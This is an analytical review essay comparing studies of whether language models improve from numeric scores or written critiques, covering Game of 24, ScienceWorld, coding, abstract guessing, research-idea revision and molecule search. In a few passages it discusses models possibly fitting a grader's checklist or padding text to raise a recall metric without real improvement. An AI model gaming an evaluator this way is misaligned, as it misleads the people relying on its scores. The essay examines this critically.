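Oddly, the best of 50 independent texts, which a program picked for its high coherence score, did worse against the learner than a single text did. The prompts may have differed, or the final judge may have ranked the texts differently from the coherence score. If the rankings did differ, the learner was optimising a flawed score and still wrote texts that the final judge preferred. Alpaca-Eval's verdicts never entered the prompt, so they were also a held-out check, although they came from a language model.

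ScienceWorld is a text game with 30 tasks from school science, such as changing the state of water. The player types actions, reads what happens, and earns points for reaching subgoals, up to 100 per task. The score comes from the game, so it contains outside information, and it is also the final measure of success. In one example, GPT-4.1 mini earned 3 points for going to the bathroom, 66 for focusing on the water in the toilet and 2 for switching on the stove in the kitchen. On its next attempt, it repeated the bathroom and toilet steps and earned the same 69 points for them.

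Song and colleagues report a lead of about 20% on ScienceWorld after enough rounds. In their table of best scores, the learner with alternating instructions reaches 88 points out of 100. That is 19% more than Reflexion (74) and 17% more than independent attempts (75), but only 6% more than Self-Refine (83).

| Method | Game of 24: puzzles solved | Creative writing: comparisons lost to the learner with scores | ScienceWorld: best score so far |
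|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, best one kept | 49% | 94% | 75 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 86% | 83 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 59% | 74 |
| Scores, alternating instructions | 90% | – | 88 |
| Scores, model picks the instruction | 84% | – | 87 |

### Whether this compares scores with critiques

Song and colleagues write that comparing their method with Self-Refine and Reflexion essentially compares scalar with verbal feedback. The experiments support a weaker claim, because all the critiques came from the learner itself. In Game of 24 and creative writing, the scores did too, so neither kind of feedback contained outside information. Those two tasks compare a model rating its own answers with a model describing what is wrong with them. Rating may well be safer, since a model that has to find a fault will often invent one. The experiments don't test critiques from a teacher who knows the answer.

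In Game of 24, the form of the score also helped. Rating each step shows where the error is, which is one of the main uses of a critique. A fairer test would have given one number per attempt or asked the critic to identify the faulty step. Song and colleagues did neither, so we can't tell how much of the jump from 47% to 90% came from using numbers and how much from judging each step separately.

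The ScienceWorld learner did not work from numbers alone either. Its prompt contained the game's reply to each action, such as "No known action matches that input". These replies are external written feedback, which a learner can use to avoid repeating a command that failed.

Reflexion is a closer comparison than Self-Refine because it used the same scores. In creative writing, the learner with scores won 59% of comparisons against Reflexion, with a standard error of 3.5 points, and 86% against Self-Refine. Reflexion passed on its written reflections to the next round, but not the earlier attempts and their scores, so the learner's lead over it could be due to misleading reflections or to the missing attempts. In ScienceWorld, both Reflexion and Self-Refine saw the scores of the latest attempt before they wrote their comments, and Self-Refine came close to the learner with scores.

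The results for other models are less one-sided. Song and colleagues tested four open models or settings on creative writing and on problems from AIME and HMMT, two American mathematics competitions for school students. They report that their method consistently beats the alternatives. In their table, it is the sole winner in seven of the twelve cells, ties in three and loses to Self-Refine in two. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 80% of the AIME problems with scores and 83% with Self-Refine. Most of the percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that there were 30 problems per competition and that this difference is a single problem. The lead of Qwen3-32B without reasoning on AIME, 47% against 43%, would also be a single problem. The clearest wins are on HMMT, where the same model without reasoning solved 33% with scores, 23% with Reflexion and 17% with Self-Refine.

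In these mathematics tests, Song and colleagues took the score from a model trained to grade answers because it gives a finer signal than comparison with the answer key. If the grading model also used the key, the learner received outside information about the right answer, whereas Self-Refine relied only on feedback the language model gave itself.

Scores do have the practical advantage of needing little computation. Song and colleagues report that producing the scores for the mathematics problems took about a thousandth of the computation needed for written feedback, and they allowed the methods that used written feedback nearly twice as much computation. A learner with scores can therefore run more rounds with the same amount of computation, even if it learns less in each.

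### Removing the scores

Song and colleagues also tested variants of their method. Results fell when they set all rewards to 0 and when they cut the history to the last three attempts. A version with no scores and only the exploration instruction did much worse, even when only its best attempt counted, so variety alone does not explain the gains. A version with scores and only the exploitation instruction did about as well as the full method.

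These tests don't settle what the numbers contribute. A reward of 0 after every attempt falsely marks good attempts as failures, which could discourage the model from building on them. The learner that explored without scores also lost the instruction to build on its best attempts. Song and colleagues did not run the cleaner test in these experiments, which is to attach wrong scores to the attempts and keep everything else the same.

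They also tested whether the scores affect Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the components that determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier part of the text. For 100 writing tasks, they put five past attempts in the prompt, labelled each one at random with a reward of 1 or 10, and compared the result with a prompt in which every reward was 1. Of 2,048 heads, 597 changed their attention with the label, and about 102 would do so by chance. Of these 597 heads, 348 attended more to attempts labelled 1 and 249 attended more to attempts labelled 10. The labels evidently affect the model's attention, but this does not show that they improve its next answer.

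### Guessing an abstract from its score

In one experiment, the score contained information that the model could not have learned in training. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ends and asked it to write the abstracts. The score was ROUGE-recall, the fraction of the words or phrases in a hidden reference text that also appear in the model's text.

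The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44. Self-Refine, which had no access to the score, leveled off at 0.45 after a few rounds. Reflexion reached 0.46. The learner that saw its past abstracts with their scores kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59.

The hidden abstract is much like the hidden checklist of product features. The evaluator checks for the abstract's words, and the score is the share that the learner has found. The learner never sees the abstract, but it can notice that the score rises when it mentions a benchmark, for example, and keep the word. If the score counts single words, the rise from 0.45 to 0.59 corresponds to about 21 words of a 150-word abstract, or only one new word every ten rounds. A systematic learner that added one candidate word per round would test 200 candidates over the same 200 rounds, and a critique that named one missing word per round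 could supply all the missing words in well under 200 rounds.

This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a bare number can reveal what the evaluator has in mind. But a better score here need not mean better work. A model that has seen only the title has to invent the method and the results. If it learns from the score that the abstract probably mentions "robustness", its text matches the reference more closely, but it doesn't know any more about the paper.

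ROUGE-recall also does not penalise surplus words, so a model can raise its score by writing longer abstracts or by including every term that might fit the title. Song and colleagues do not report the length of the abstracts or the share of their words that occur in the reference, so some of the gain may come from longer texts. That would still be learning from the score if the score led the model to write more, but not if the model simply kept adding to its earlier abstracts regardless of the score.

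### The same attempts with false scores

The strongest challenge to these findings comes from Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. They ran the same kind of loop with true and false scores on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and on ScienceWorld. In the programming tasks, the score is the share of tests that the program passes. Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, went through 50 rounds of programming or 10 rounds of ScienceWorld under four conditions:

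- True scores.
- Flipped scores, so that the worst attempt carries the highest number and the best attempt the lowest.
- Random scores.
- No scores, only the past attempts.

Kwon and colleagues reproduced the basic effect, as the model did clearly better with true scores than when it made independent attempts. But it improved almost as much with random scores or no scores. Even with flipped scores, it did much better than with independent attempts, although it did slightly worse than with true scores on the programming problems.

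The statistical comparison is less decisive than the curves. On HumanEval+, true scores raised the share of tests passed by 3.7 percentage points compared with no scores, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5.6-point drop to a 13-point gain. All six such comparisons were consistent with no effect, but with only 40 tasks per set, some were also consistent with an effect large enough to matter. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have proved the effect is zero.

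In this experiment, each learner built its own history, so the attempts in the prompt could differ between conditions. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they drew five independent attempts per problem, put the same five in the prompt under every condition and varied only the scores. They tested six models on 60 programming problems, giving 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, showing the attempts with their true scores did not improve on starting from scratch. In 133, it did, but random or flipped scores worked at least as well. True scores beat starting from scratch, random scores and flipped scores in only 14 pairs (4%).

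The count of 14 is weaker evidence against the value of scores than it appears. If scores made no difference and ties never occurred, true scores would still beat both false versions in at least a third of the 147 pairs with an improvement, or 49. The actual number is much lower, so ties were probably common (otherwise true scores would have to be harmful). Kwon and colleagues count a tie as an improvement that doesn't depend on the score, but problems that the model solves under every condition, or under none, can't show whether the score matters. The count therefore shows that true scores rarely had a visible advantage on a particular problem, but not how large their effect is on problems where the score could matter.

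A third experiment measures this effect more directly. If the model learns from scores, an attempt with a high score should become more likely to reappear, and an attempt with a low score less likely. For an attempt $\tau$ among the attempts $C$ in the prompt, Kwon and colleagues calculate

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q, C) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q, C \setminus \{\tau\})$$

where $q$ is the task with its instruction, $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes exactly $\tau$, and the logarithms are averages per token. The difference shows how much more likely the model is to repeat an attempt because that attempt is in its prompt.

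Without scores, the difference for the worst of ten attempts was 0.416, meaning that seeing a failed program made the model about 1.5 times as likely to write each of its tokens. Adding the true, low score reduced the difference to 0.360, and labelling the attempt as the best one raised it to 0.474. The scores thus moved the model in the right direction, but by at most 0.058 relative to no score, which is 14% of the effect of showing the attempt at all.

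That 14% depends on the starting point. Comparing the low label with the high one gives a change of 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. The score still has less influence than the attempt itself, and an attempt's position in the prompt can matter more than its score. The best attempt reappeared in 3.0% of the model's answers with true scores and in 1.6% with its score flipped, but in 13.2% when Kwon and colleagues moved it to the end of the list. About 30% of the answers repeated some attempt from the prompt, and asking for a meaningfully different approach hardly changed this share.

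If the scores contribute little, it is unclear why the attempts help. Kwon and colleagues found that the attempts didn't need to be correct. Shuffling the lines of past programs, mixing lines from two programs or inserting a random token that broke the code left the results about the same, at 24% to 25% of tests passed. Replacing the attempts with attempts at a different problem cut the pass rate to 12%, and replacing them with random tokens cut it to 10%. They conclude that the model benefits from seeing what attempts at this problem look like. In the same comparison, however, a history the model had built up in the loop was no better than ten independent attempts, so there was little sign of the learning the loop is supposed to produce.

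In an additional test, they replaced the score with one of four labels, from "failure" to "success", and the model did about as well in ScienceWorld as with true numbers. It did noticeably worse with flipped labels, whereas flipped numbers had made no clear difference. The labels contain less information than the numbers, but they seem to influence the model more. In another test, Reflexion, which replaces the attempts with written reflections, also matched true scores in ScienceWorld, though it lagged by 14 points in the experiments of Song and colleagues.

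### What could explain the disagreement

Kwon and colleagues tested three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters (weights) and three small commercial ones, whereas the main results of Song and colleagues come from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Kwon and colleagues note that models with more than 100 billion parameters remain untested. In ScienceWorld, the difference in skill was large. With the simplest agent, GPT-4.1 mini reached a best score of 69 points, while Qwen-3.5-9B averaged below −30 with fixed histories. The gap is partly due to comparing a best score with an average, and partly to the game's penalty of up to 100 points for a serious mistake. A learner that keeps making fatal mistakes may not get far enough for finer differences in score to help.

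Some independent evidence suggests that larger models use scores better. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, put eight scored answers in the prompt and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Answers with higher scores tended to rise more in probability, with a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.52 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.65 to 0.74 for one with 70 billion. When they shuffled the scores, the correlation fell to about zero.

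Results can follow the order of the scores perfectly even when the effect is tiny, so this correlation is compatible with a 14% effect. The position of the answers may also explain it, because Kaneko and Baldwin listed them from the lowest to the highest score, and Kwon and colleagues found that models favour good attempts at the end of the list. If the answers stayed in the same order when the scores were shuffled, the correlation would have vanished even if the model had responded only to position. But the scores themselves seem to matter, because the correlation was much weaker without them and fell when Kaneko and Baldwin blanked out the model's internal representation of the score in its later layers.

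Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-5-mini was one of the strongest models Kwon and colleagues tested. It improved on 39 of 60 problems when it saw past attempts, but true scores beat both kinds of false scores on only two of them.

The kind of score probably matters more. In Game of 24, every step had its own rating, and in ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues put a reward after each action. Kwon and colleagues gave one pass rate for a whole program, and their ScienceWorld prompt introduced past games with their total scores. From a total of 69 points, the learner can't tell whether the points came from the bathroom or the stove. It loses little when a number like that is removed, especially since the game's written replies stay in the prompt. It would lose much more without the step ratings in Game of 24.

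The papers also differ in how much history they use and how they measure success. Song and colleagues put as many attempts in the prompt as would fit, and their results fell when they kept only three. Kwon and colleagues showed at most ten in the programming tasks, picked at random, so the prompt could leave out the best attempt. Most of the results in Song and colleagues' tables for Game of 24 and ScienceWorld count the best attempt so far. This favours a learner that varies its answers, which their exploration instruction encourages. Kwon and colleagues averaged the score of each round. They also tried telling the model to imitate good attempts or avoid repeating bad ones, and the scores still made little difference. However, they did not alternate between exploring and exploiting.

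Models can respond more to words than to numbers, even in very simple tasks. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had models choose repeatedly among three options with fixed rewards. When the worst option was labeled "Highest", Qwen3-32B lost 71% to 90% of the reward it could have lost, compared with about 16% when the labels were random characters. The models also tried other options more readily after negative rewards than after positive ones, although the differences between the options were the same. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models often settle too early on a reward they already know.

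Scores may still be useful. In Kwon and colleagues' programming tasks, a program that put only the highest-scoring attempts in the prompt did better than one that used only the lowest-scoring attempts. Scores may therefore help most when something outside the model uses them to choose what the model sees. Song and colleagues deliberately left out this kind of selection.

Song and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the challenge yet. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), from the same month, still presents as settled the claim that a model can maximise a numeric reward while it answers.

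The abstract experiment would be a good place to test the two accounts, because the hidden wording is not in the model's training data and the model can learn about it only through the score. If GPT-4.1 mini received its past abstracts with shuffled scores and its recall still rose from 0.45 to near 0.59, the gain would come from longer texts or repeated exposure to its own attempts. If recall stayed near 0.45, the model must have used the real scores to move towards a text it had never seen.

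## A verdict compared with an explanation from the same judge

Measuring what an explanation adds to a verdict requires keeping the task, the learner and the judge the same and changing only how much the judge tells the learner. The comparisons in the last section did not do this, because the comments came from the learner itself. A few other studies come closer, and in most of them the longer feedback helps, though it hardly helps very small models.

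### One sentence in place of a critique

The most direct test is part of a study about training, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered a question. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, criticised the answer in writing, and the small model answered again. In a second version, the small model received only the sentence "Your previous answer was incorrect", or "correct" if it was.

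This comparison used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies, and MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. It also used two training methods, ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers and self-distillation, which trains the model to write as its first answer what it would otherwise write only after reading the critique.

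Their learning curves show that, on both tasks and with both methods, the learner with critiques generally did better than the learner with the one-sentence verdict, in both its first and second answers. The one exception they report is Knights and Knaves with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the kind of feedback made little difference to the first answer. They attribute this to the method having no step that carries what the model learns from feedback over to answers it gives without feedback.

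The main results mostly fit this explanation. The untrained model solved 5.8% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles on the first try. Reinforcement learning on single answers raised this to 37.3%, and reinforcement learning on two answers with a critique in between raised it to only 35.2%, while self-distillation raised it to 80.2%. But on the Binary Matrix puzzle, reinforcement learning on two answers reached 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for single answers, so training on the second answer can sometimes improve the first without a special step.

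The first answer shows what training has stored in the weights. Only the second answer, which the model writes with the feedback in its prompt, bears on in-context learning. Even that evidence is indirect, because each model had been trained with the same type of feedback it received, either critiques or verdicts, and some of the gap may come from that training.

The verdict also gave the model almost no information. Unless they state otherwise, Song, Chen and colleagues ended an exchange as soon as the answer was right, so a model that got a second try could already conclude that its first answer was wrong. A puzzle with five people has 32 possible answers, and "incorrect" rules out one of them, while a remark that the model has misjudged one particular person rules out 16. The puzzle contains everything the learner needs, so the critique doesn't have to reveal a hidden criterion, only show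 where the reasoning went wrong. In the examples that Song, Chen and colleagues describe, it did this by pointing out arithmetic errors or by getting the model to stop claiming that every problem was impossible.

### The same comparison with fixed weights

Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, kept the models' weights fixed and gave them up to 20 rounds per problem, with all earlier attempts and feedback in the prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they compared several kinds of feedback on two sets of mathematics problems and the coding problems in the LiveBench benchmark. The table gives the share of problems solved in the best round.

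| Feedback | AIME 2025 | OmniMath | LiveBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own critique | 60.0% | 50.5% | 57.8% |
| Right or wrong, pass or fail | 70.0% | 74.5% | 71.9% |
| Fuller test output | – | – | 78.1% |
| Own critique plus verdict or test output | 76.7% | 73.5% | 81.2% |

In the coding column, the pass/fail signal and the fuller output both come from running the same program on the same problem. The model solved 6.2 percentage points more problems with the fuller output, or about four more in every 64, which is a modest gain for a much longer message. A bare verdict from outside beat the model's own critique by much more, 14 points on coding and 24 on OmniMath. For this model, it mattered more whether the feedback contained outside information than whether it included an explanation.

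A verdict of "correct" signals that the model should keep its answer, an advantage that Huang and colleagues warned about. Tu and colleagues therefore treat right/wrong feedback, which real users can rarely supply, as an upper bound. The advantage doesn't affect the coding comparison much, since the test output also shows whether a program passed.

Adding the model's own critique to the outside signal helped on AIME and on coding, but not on OmniMath. The gain on AIME 2025 was only two problems out of 30. Still, it would make sense for the verdict and the critique to complement each other, since the model can use the verdict to decide whether to change its answer and the critique for ideas about what to change.

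These figures are weak evidence of how quickly each learner improved. Pass/fail feedback produced its best result in round 13 and the fuller output in round 15, so the learner with more information reached a higher peak, but no sooner. The timing of the best of 20 rounds is a poor measure of speed because, once a learner levels off, which round scores highest is a matter of chance. Tu and colleagues do report that most of the gains came early.

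### Saying which way to change

Unlike a verdict, an explanation can show where the fault is, what kind of fault it is, and how to correct it. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to separate these kinds of information. In its example, a customer who says "This coffee is too hot for me" gives directional feedback, because the barista learns which way to change the temperature, though not by how much. The feedback is non-directional if the customer says only that the temperature is "not quite right". The barista then knows to change the temperature, rather than the acidity, sweetness or another property, but not whether to raise or lower it, whereas a score would give neither piece of information.

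The researchers tested this with hidden mathematical functions. In each step, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 proposed two numbers and saw the function's value, which it had to make as small as possible within ten steps. Some runs added directional feedback, the exact rate at which the result changed with each number. Others added non-directional feedback about which of the two numbers to change. The researchers chose four functions whose lowest point was not at (0, 0), because the models tended to guess (0, 0) whatever the problem.

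GPT-4 could often improve from the values alone, but GPT-3.5 often failed to. With feedback, both did better, and their final proposals were about as good as those of gradient descent, the standard numerical method, with a small fixed step. The prompts with feedback also instructed the model to incorporate the suggestion, which weakens the comparison.

The advantage of directional feedback is easy to calculate. A learner that sees only values can estimate the direction by changing one number slightly and comparing:

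$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_1} \approx \frac{J(x_1 + h,\; x_2) - J(x_1, x_2)}{h}$$

Here $J$ is the hidden function, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two numbers, and $h$ is a small change. To estimate the full direction, the learner needs one attempt as a starting point and one more for each number, or three in total. It can therefore make three estimates in ten steps, whereas directional feedback gives it the direction at every step. With 20 properties that might be wrong, a single estimate would take 21 attempts. A remark that singles out one fault is therefore more useful when more things could be wrong with an attempt.

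A correct direction can still mislead. One of the functions in the test, Rosenbrock's, is

$$J(x, y) = (1 - x)^2 + 100\,(y - x^2)^2$$

and its lowest point is at $x = 1$, $y = 1$. At $x = 0.5$, $y = 1$, the function falls fastest if the learner raises $x$ and lowers $y$ by almost the same amount, although $y$ already has its final value. The advice is right for a small step from this point and wrong about the destination. Comments on a draft have the same weakness. "Shorten the opening" may be good advice for this version, but a learner that applies it in every round will end up with no opening.

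Nie and colleagues also had the model compare its past proposals with their values and write itself advice on what to change. This worked better than the values alone, though not as well as the true direction. The advice contained no information not already in the prompt, so a model that only reads a list of scores evidently doesn't use all the information in them.

Later work builds on the same distinction. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, including Nie, naming the first wrong step corresponds roughly to non-directional feedback, and correcting it to directional feedback. *Feedback Descent* (2025), a method for improving texts and drawings step by step, treats written comments as rough directional cues because they are not literal gradients.

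A remark can also direct a model towards a problem it would not have noticed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models that revised an answer using the user's written feedback made targeted corrections, while models without it made broader changes of style. In cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the user's complaint, a model then revised the failed revision again, this time with the feedback. A judge preferred the result to the failed revision. The test shows that such corrections can be added late, but it does not measure how often feedback succeeds, because it used only cases where the feedback had already worked once.

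### Revising research ideas with a judge's comments

When the task is to optimize a mathematical function, a better value is a better result, but better scores on most written work may only mean that the text has moved closer to the grader's taste. *EvoIdeator* (2026) shows how hard it is to distinguish this from real improvement.

In this study, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, read a research question with a short literature review and proposed a research idea. Another language model, acting as judge, checked the proposal against nine items, such as whether it stated a specific question and why it mattered, whether it was feasible, and whether it had the required length. For each failed item, the judge identified the offending passage, described the problem and proposed an edit. The model then revised its proposal once. The researchers tested both the original model and a version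 trained with rewards and comments from the same checklist. The table gives the share of proposals that passed each item before and after revision, over 96 test questions. It omits the layout item, which nearly all proposals passed.

| Checklist item | Untrained: draft | Untrained: revised | Trained: draft | Trained: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding in earlier work | 85% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
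| Feasibility | 9% | 25% | 19% | 31% |
| Problem | 5% | 91% | 6% | 94% |
| Risks | 1% | 19% | 3% | 35% |
| Method | 8% | 39% | 18% | 58% |
| Writing | 75% | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| Innovation | 21% | 41% | 32% | 47% |
| Length | 41% | 33% | 37% | 18% |

On average, the untrained model's proposals passed 2.5 of these eight items before revision and 4.3 after it, while the trained model's passed 3.1 and 4.8. The comments helped the untrained model at least as much as the trained one, so the result is about in-context learning as well as training. Neither model improved when it revised its proposals without comments.

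The study's learners, however, received either full comments or nothing, so we can't tell how much the quoted passages and suggested edits added. The list of failed items alone, which is a score for each criterion, might have been enough, since a model that reads "Problem: failed" can probably guess that it should say why its question matters.

We also can't tell whether the ideas improved, because the comments and the final scores came from the same checklist. As a precaution, the researchers had one model (a distilled version of DeepSeek R1) write the comments and another (DeepSeek-V3.2) assign the scores. This guards against the biases of a particular judge, but not against the limits of the checklist. No human experts rated the proposals, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

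The pattern of gains gives some reason to suspect a closer fit to the grader. The share that passed the Problem item jumped from 5% to 91% in a single revision. A model with 4 billion parameters is unlikely to have found a much better research question in one step, and more likely to have added the missing statement of why the question matters. That does improve a proposal, but the idea may be the same as before. Feasibility, which is harder to repair with an extra sentence, rose by only 16 points. (The small gain on risks doesn't fit this pattern, since a proposal can also address risks in a sentence or two.)

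Meanwhile, the share of proposals with the required length fell. The largest drop was in Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, from 81% to 50%. Length was one of the items checked, but the judge commented only on failed items, so a proposal that had met the limit received no reminder of it. Additions made in response to the comments then probably pushed it over.

The trained model's gains also depended on which model wrote the comments. Its score rose from 4.09 to 5.81 out of nine with comments from the judge used in training, from 4.05 to 6.02 with comments from DeepSeek-V3.2, and only from 3.97 to 5.13 with comments from Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers attribute this to a "dialect" of feedback that the model had learned from DeepSeek models. But DeepSeek-V3.2 also appears to have graded this test, since the totals match those of the main experiment. If so, the most helpful comments came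 from the grader itself, and they may have conveyed how it applies the checklist. Human ratings, or a second checklist that the comments never drew on, could distinguish the two explanations.

### Small models that repeat a failed call

An accurate explanation can also make a learner more likely to repeat the mistake it describes. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) examined what happens when a model calls a software tool, the call fails, and the next prompt contains both the call and the error message. Most agent programs, which let a model act step by step, build prompts this way. He tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

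Gumaan's measure is close to the one Kwon and colleagues used. He took the log probability that the model would write exactly the failed call, summed over the whole call. He then compared this value before and after adding the call and its error message to the prompt. If the record of the failure works as it should, the value falls. The unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

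In a simulated office with twelve tools for things like calendars, contacts and files, the log probability of the failed call rose for all six models, by 17.4 nats on average. That is about one nat per token, so each token of the failed call became 2.8 times as likely. Among four candidate calls, including the right one, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The same happened when three of the models repaired short Python programs and read the real error output.

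To explain this, Gumaan split the effect in two. He replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded", and measured how much more likely the call became just because it was in the prompt, which is the copying effect. The remaining change, from the neutral message to the error message, is the effect of learning that the call had failed. On the office tasks, copying accounted for 14.5 nats. The error message should have made the call less likely, but it added another 2.8 nats, perhaps because it mentioned the tool and its argument again. In program repair, the error message did make the failed call less likely, but only very slightly. For one model with 360 million parameters, copying added 71.0 nats and the error message took away 0.7.

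Several controls support this reading:

- A false message that the call had succeeded gave nearly the same result as the error message. The difference was less than 3 nats for every model.
- A neutral message as long as the error message left the copying effect as large as before, so the length of the text was not the cause.
- When the prompt recorded the failure of a different, similar call, the original call was 13.7 nats less likely than when its own failure was on record. Most of the effect therefore came from that particular string of text.
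- When the program replaced the failed call with a short description of the failure, the call became 13.2 nats less likely. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well.

Gumaan also varied how much the error message explained, which is the closest parallel to comparing verdicts with critiques. One version gave only the name of the error type, and another added to the original message the correct form of the call and a hint about the argument to use. Neither measurably changed the probability that the model repeated the failed call, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Quoting the failed call in the message, as Python's error output does by default, made repetition slightly more likely. These figures cover only the chance of repeating the mistake, so a hint might have made the correct call more likely without changing them.

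The test probably makes the problem look worse than it is in practice. Gumaan made the failed calls by altering correct ones, so that all models would face the same mistakes. No model would have written these calls as its most likely answer beforehand, so repetition could only increase. Exact repetition was also concentrated in the SmolLM2 family, whose three versions would have written the failed call again in 27% to 43% of cases, compared with 3% or zero for the other three models.

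The comparison looks different when a model makes its own mistakes. Gumaan had a model with 500 million parameters work on 24 office tasks, always choosing its most likely next word. When failed calls and their error messages stayed in the prompt, 31% of the model's failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failure. When he deleted each failed call and its error message, the figure rose to 80%, because the prompt was the same as before the failure and the model wrote the same call again. Keeping a record of failures was therefore much better than keeping none, even for a model that barely uses error messages.

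Fewer repetitions did not lead to more solved tasks. Blocking the model from repeating any failed call cut exact repeats to 8%, but the model still solved 42% of the tasks. Instructing it not to repeat failed calls raised this to 58%, from 10 tasks to 14, without clearly affecting repetition. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for this result, and the sample is too small to rely on.

It is unclear how large a model must be before the copying stops. Within each family, the larger model copied less. A straight line fitted to the six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. Kwon and colleagues found a weaker pull toward copying, about 0.4 nats per token, when they showed models their past programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more coding problems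 when it got fuller test output, so in a large model the explanation can outweigh whatever copying remains. For a very small model, it seems better to describe the failure than to quote it.

### Explanations that are wrong

So far the judges have mostly been right. A learner that trusts its critic will also follow a bad critique, and a simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose that a share $a$ of the first answers is right. The critic finds fault with a share $d$ of the wrong answers, and the learner manages to correct a share $r$ of those. The critic also finds fault with a share $f$ of the right answers, and the learner spoils each of them. The share of right answers then changes by

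$$(1 - a)\,d\,r - a f$$

Suppose a critic detects 80% of wrong answers and wrongly faults 10% of right ones, and the learner corrects half of the detected mistakes but abandons every right answer the critic faults. If half of the learner's first answers are right, the critiques raise the share of right answers by 15 percentage points. If 90% are right, the same critic lowers the share by 5 points. Feedback of the same quality can therefore help a weak learner and hurt a strong one, unless the strong one can reject bad advice.

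Some models do reject a false verdict. Tu and colleagues told models after every attempt that the answer was wrong, or after every attempt that it was right, regardless of the truth. On AIME 2025, GPT-5 mini reached 93.3% in its best round with its own feedback, 91.7% when every verdict was "incorrect" and 90.0% when every verdict was "correct". The older o4-mini dropped from 91.1% to 83.3% and 73.3%, respectively. The constant "correct" verdicts may have hurt o4-mini more because they gave it no reason to look for its mistakes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the constant "incorrect" verdicts hurt it more.

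A false explanation could do more harm than these false verdicts, because it also points the model in a wrong direction. But *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025), which gave code models feedback as a paragraph, a sentence or code, found them generally robust to misleading feedback. Paragraphs produced the most changes in how the programs behaved and looked, and paragraphs and code led to the best results.

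Training may weaken this resistance. Tayal and colleagues warn that models that learn from critiques during training may come to follow them indiscriminately, and they cite work in which models gave in to feedback that was wrong but not malicious. Song, Chen and colleagues reward a model for making good use of a judge's comments, but they did not report testing it with wrong comments.

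## Written feedback in the search for better molecules, drawings and prompts

Critiques may help most in a long search, where a model makes hundreds of attempts at one design and each attempt requires a simulation or a batch of test questions. Researchers at Stanford built Feedback Descent for such searches and tested it on drug molecules, drawings and prompts. For the molecules, they also ran versions without the written feedback. With prompts, researchers can easily keep some test questions out of the search, and other studies have used such questions to measure how much of the gain is real.

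### Two molecules and a table of properties

Feedback Descent has two components. The evaluator, which can be a language model, a program or a person, comments on candidates. The editor, a language model with fixed weights, revises them. A round goes like this:

1. The editor reads the best candidate so far and the comments from earlier rounds, and writes a new candidate.
2. The evaluator compares the new candidate with the best one, picks a winner and explains the choice.
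3. The program adds the explanation to the history. If the new candidate won, it becomes the best one.

In the molecule experiments, the editor sees the ten best candidates instead of one. The goal there is a small molecule that binds strongly to a given protein, an early step in developing a drug. The editor writes each molecule as a line of letters and symbols that represent its atoms and bonds. A docking program then simulates how the molecule fits the protein and estimates how strongly it binds. The score combines this estimate with a penalty:

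$$s = -\text{Vina} - 10\,(1 - \text{QED})$$

The Vina score estimates binding energy, and more negative values mean stronger binding. QED rates how drug-like the molecule is, from 0 to 1.

Stanford AI Lab gives an example with two molecules and the protein ADRB1, the target of the common heart drug metoprolol. Molecule 1 scores 5.037, and molecule 2, which is metoprolol itself, scores 4.236. From these numbers, a learner can tell that molecule 1 is better, but not why. The evaluator can also report the properties of both:

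| Property | Molecule 1 | Molecule 2 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking score (Vina) | −6.8 | −7.1 | Molecule 1 binds more weakly |
| QED (drug-likeness) | 0.824 | 0.714 | Molecule 1 looks more like a typical drug |
| Basic amines | 0 | 1 | Molecule 1 lacks a group that would attach to the protein |
| Rotatable bonds | 1 | 9 | Molecule 1 is rigid, which helps its QED but fixes it in the wrong pose |
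| LogP (preference for fat over water) | 4.3 | 1.6 | Molecule 1 may dissolve poorly |

The first two rows are enough to reproduce the scores, since 6.8 − 1.76 is about 5.04 and 7.1 − 2.86 is about 4.24. So the molecule with the higher score is the weaker binder. A chemist would conclude that the next candidate should keep molecule 1's ring structure and add a basic amine.

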